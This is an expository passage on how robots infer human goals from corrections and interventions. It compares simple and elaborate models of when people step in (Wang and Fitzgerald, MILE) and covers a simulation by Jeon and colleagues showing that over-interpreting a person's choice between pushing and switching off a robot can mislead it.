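If people's signals depend on their habits and beliefs, a designer may want to model those too, but a more detailed model can be wrong in more ways. Wang and Fitzgerald used corrections to a real robot arm to test a model of when people step in. It assumes that a person's opinion of the arm's motion falls steadily until they step in. A more elaborate version let that opinion rise to a peak first. The simpler model was better at inferring the person's goal, and its predictions of when they would step in were off by an average of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 for the elaborate version.

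Wang and Fitzgerald also adapted an earlier method, MILE, which models what the person expects the robot to do. The adapted version was worse at inferring goals than a combination of two simple models, one for when people correct and one for how. Its inferences also became significantly less accurate for people who were not in the training data, while those of the simple models did not. The original MILE learns policies instead of values, so adapting it may have made it less accurate.

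A simulation by Jeon and colleagues shows how a wrong model can do active harm. When a person can either push a robot or switch it off, which they choose is also informative. If they switch off the arm as it swings towards the laptop, a simple robot infers that stopping was better than carrying on. A more sophisticated robot also infers that stopping was better than any push the person could have made. If the person weighed up both options, this extra inference is correct, and in the simulation it led to better behaviour.

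But some people will hit the switch because it is closer, and the sophisticated robot will then draw a conclusion from where they happened to be standing. When the simulated person picked between the two signals at random, robots that assumed a deliberate choice did worse than robots that ignored the choice. Misjudging how carefully the person chose did little harm as long as the person gave the choice at least moderate thought. Jeon and colleagues conclude that a robot should drop the assumption if it detects that someone chooses badly. Detecting this takes several interventions from the same person, so a robot with a new user would do better to start with the simple model.
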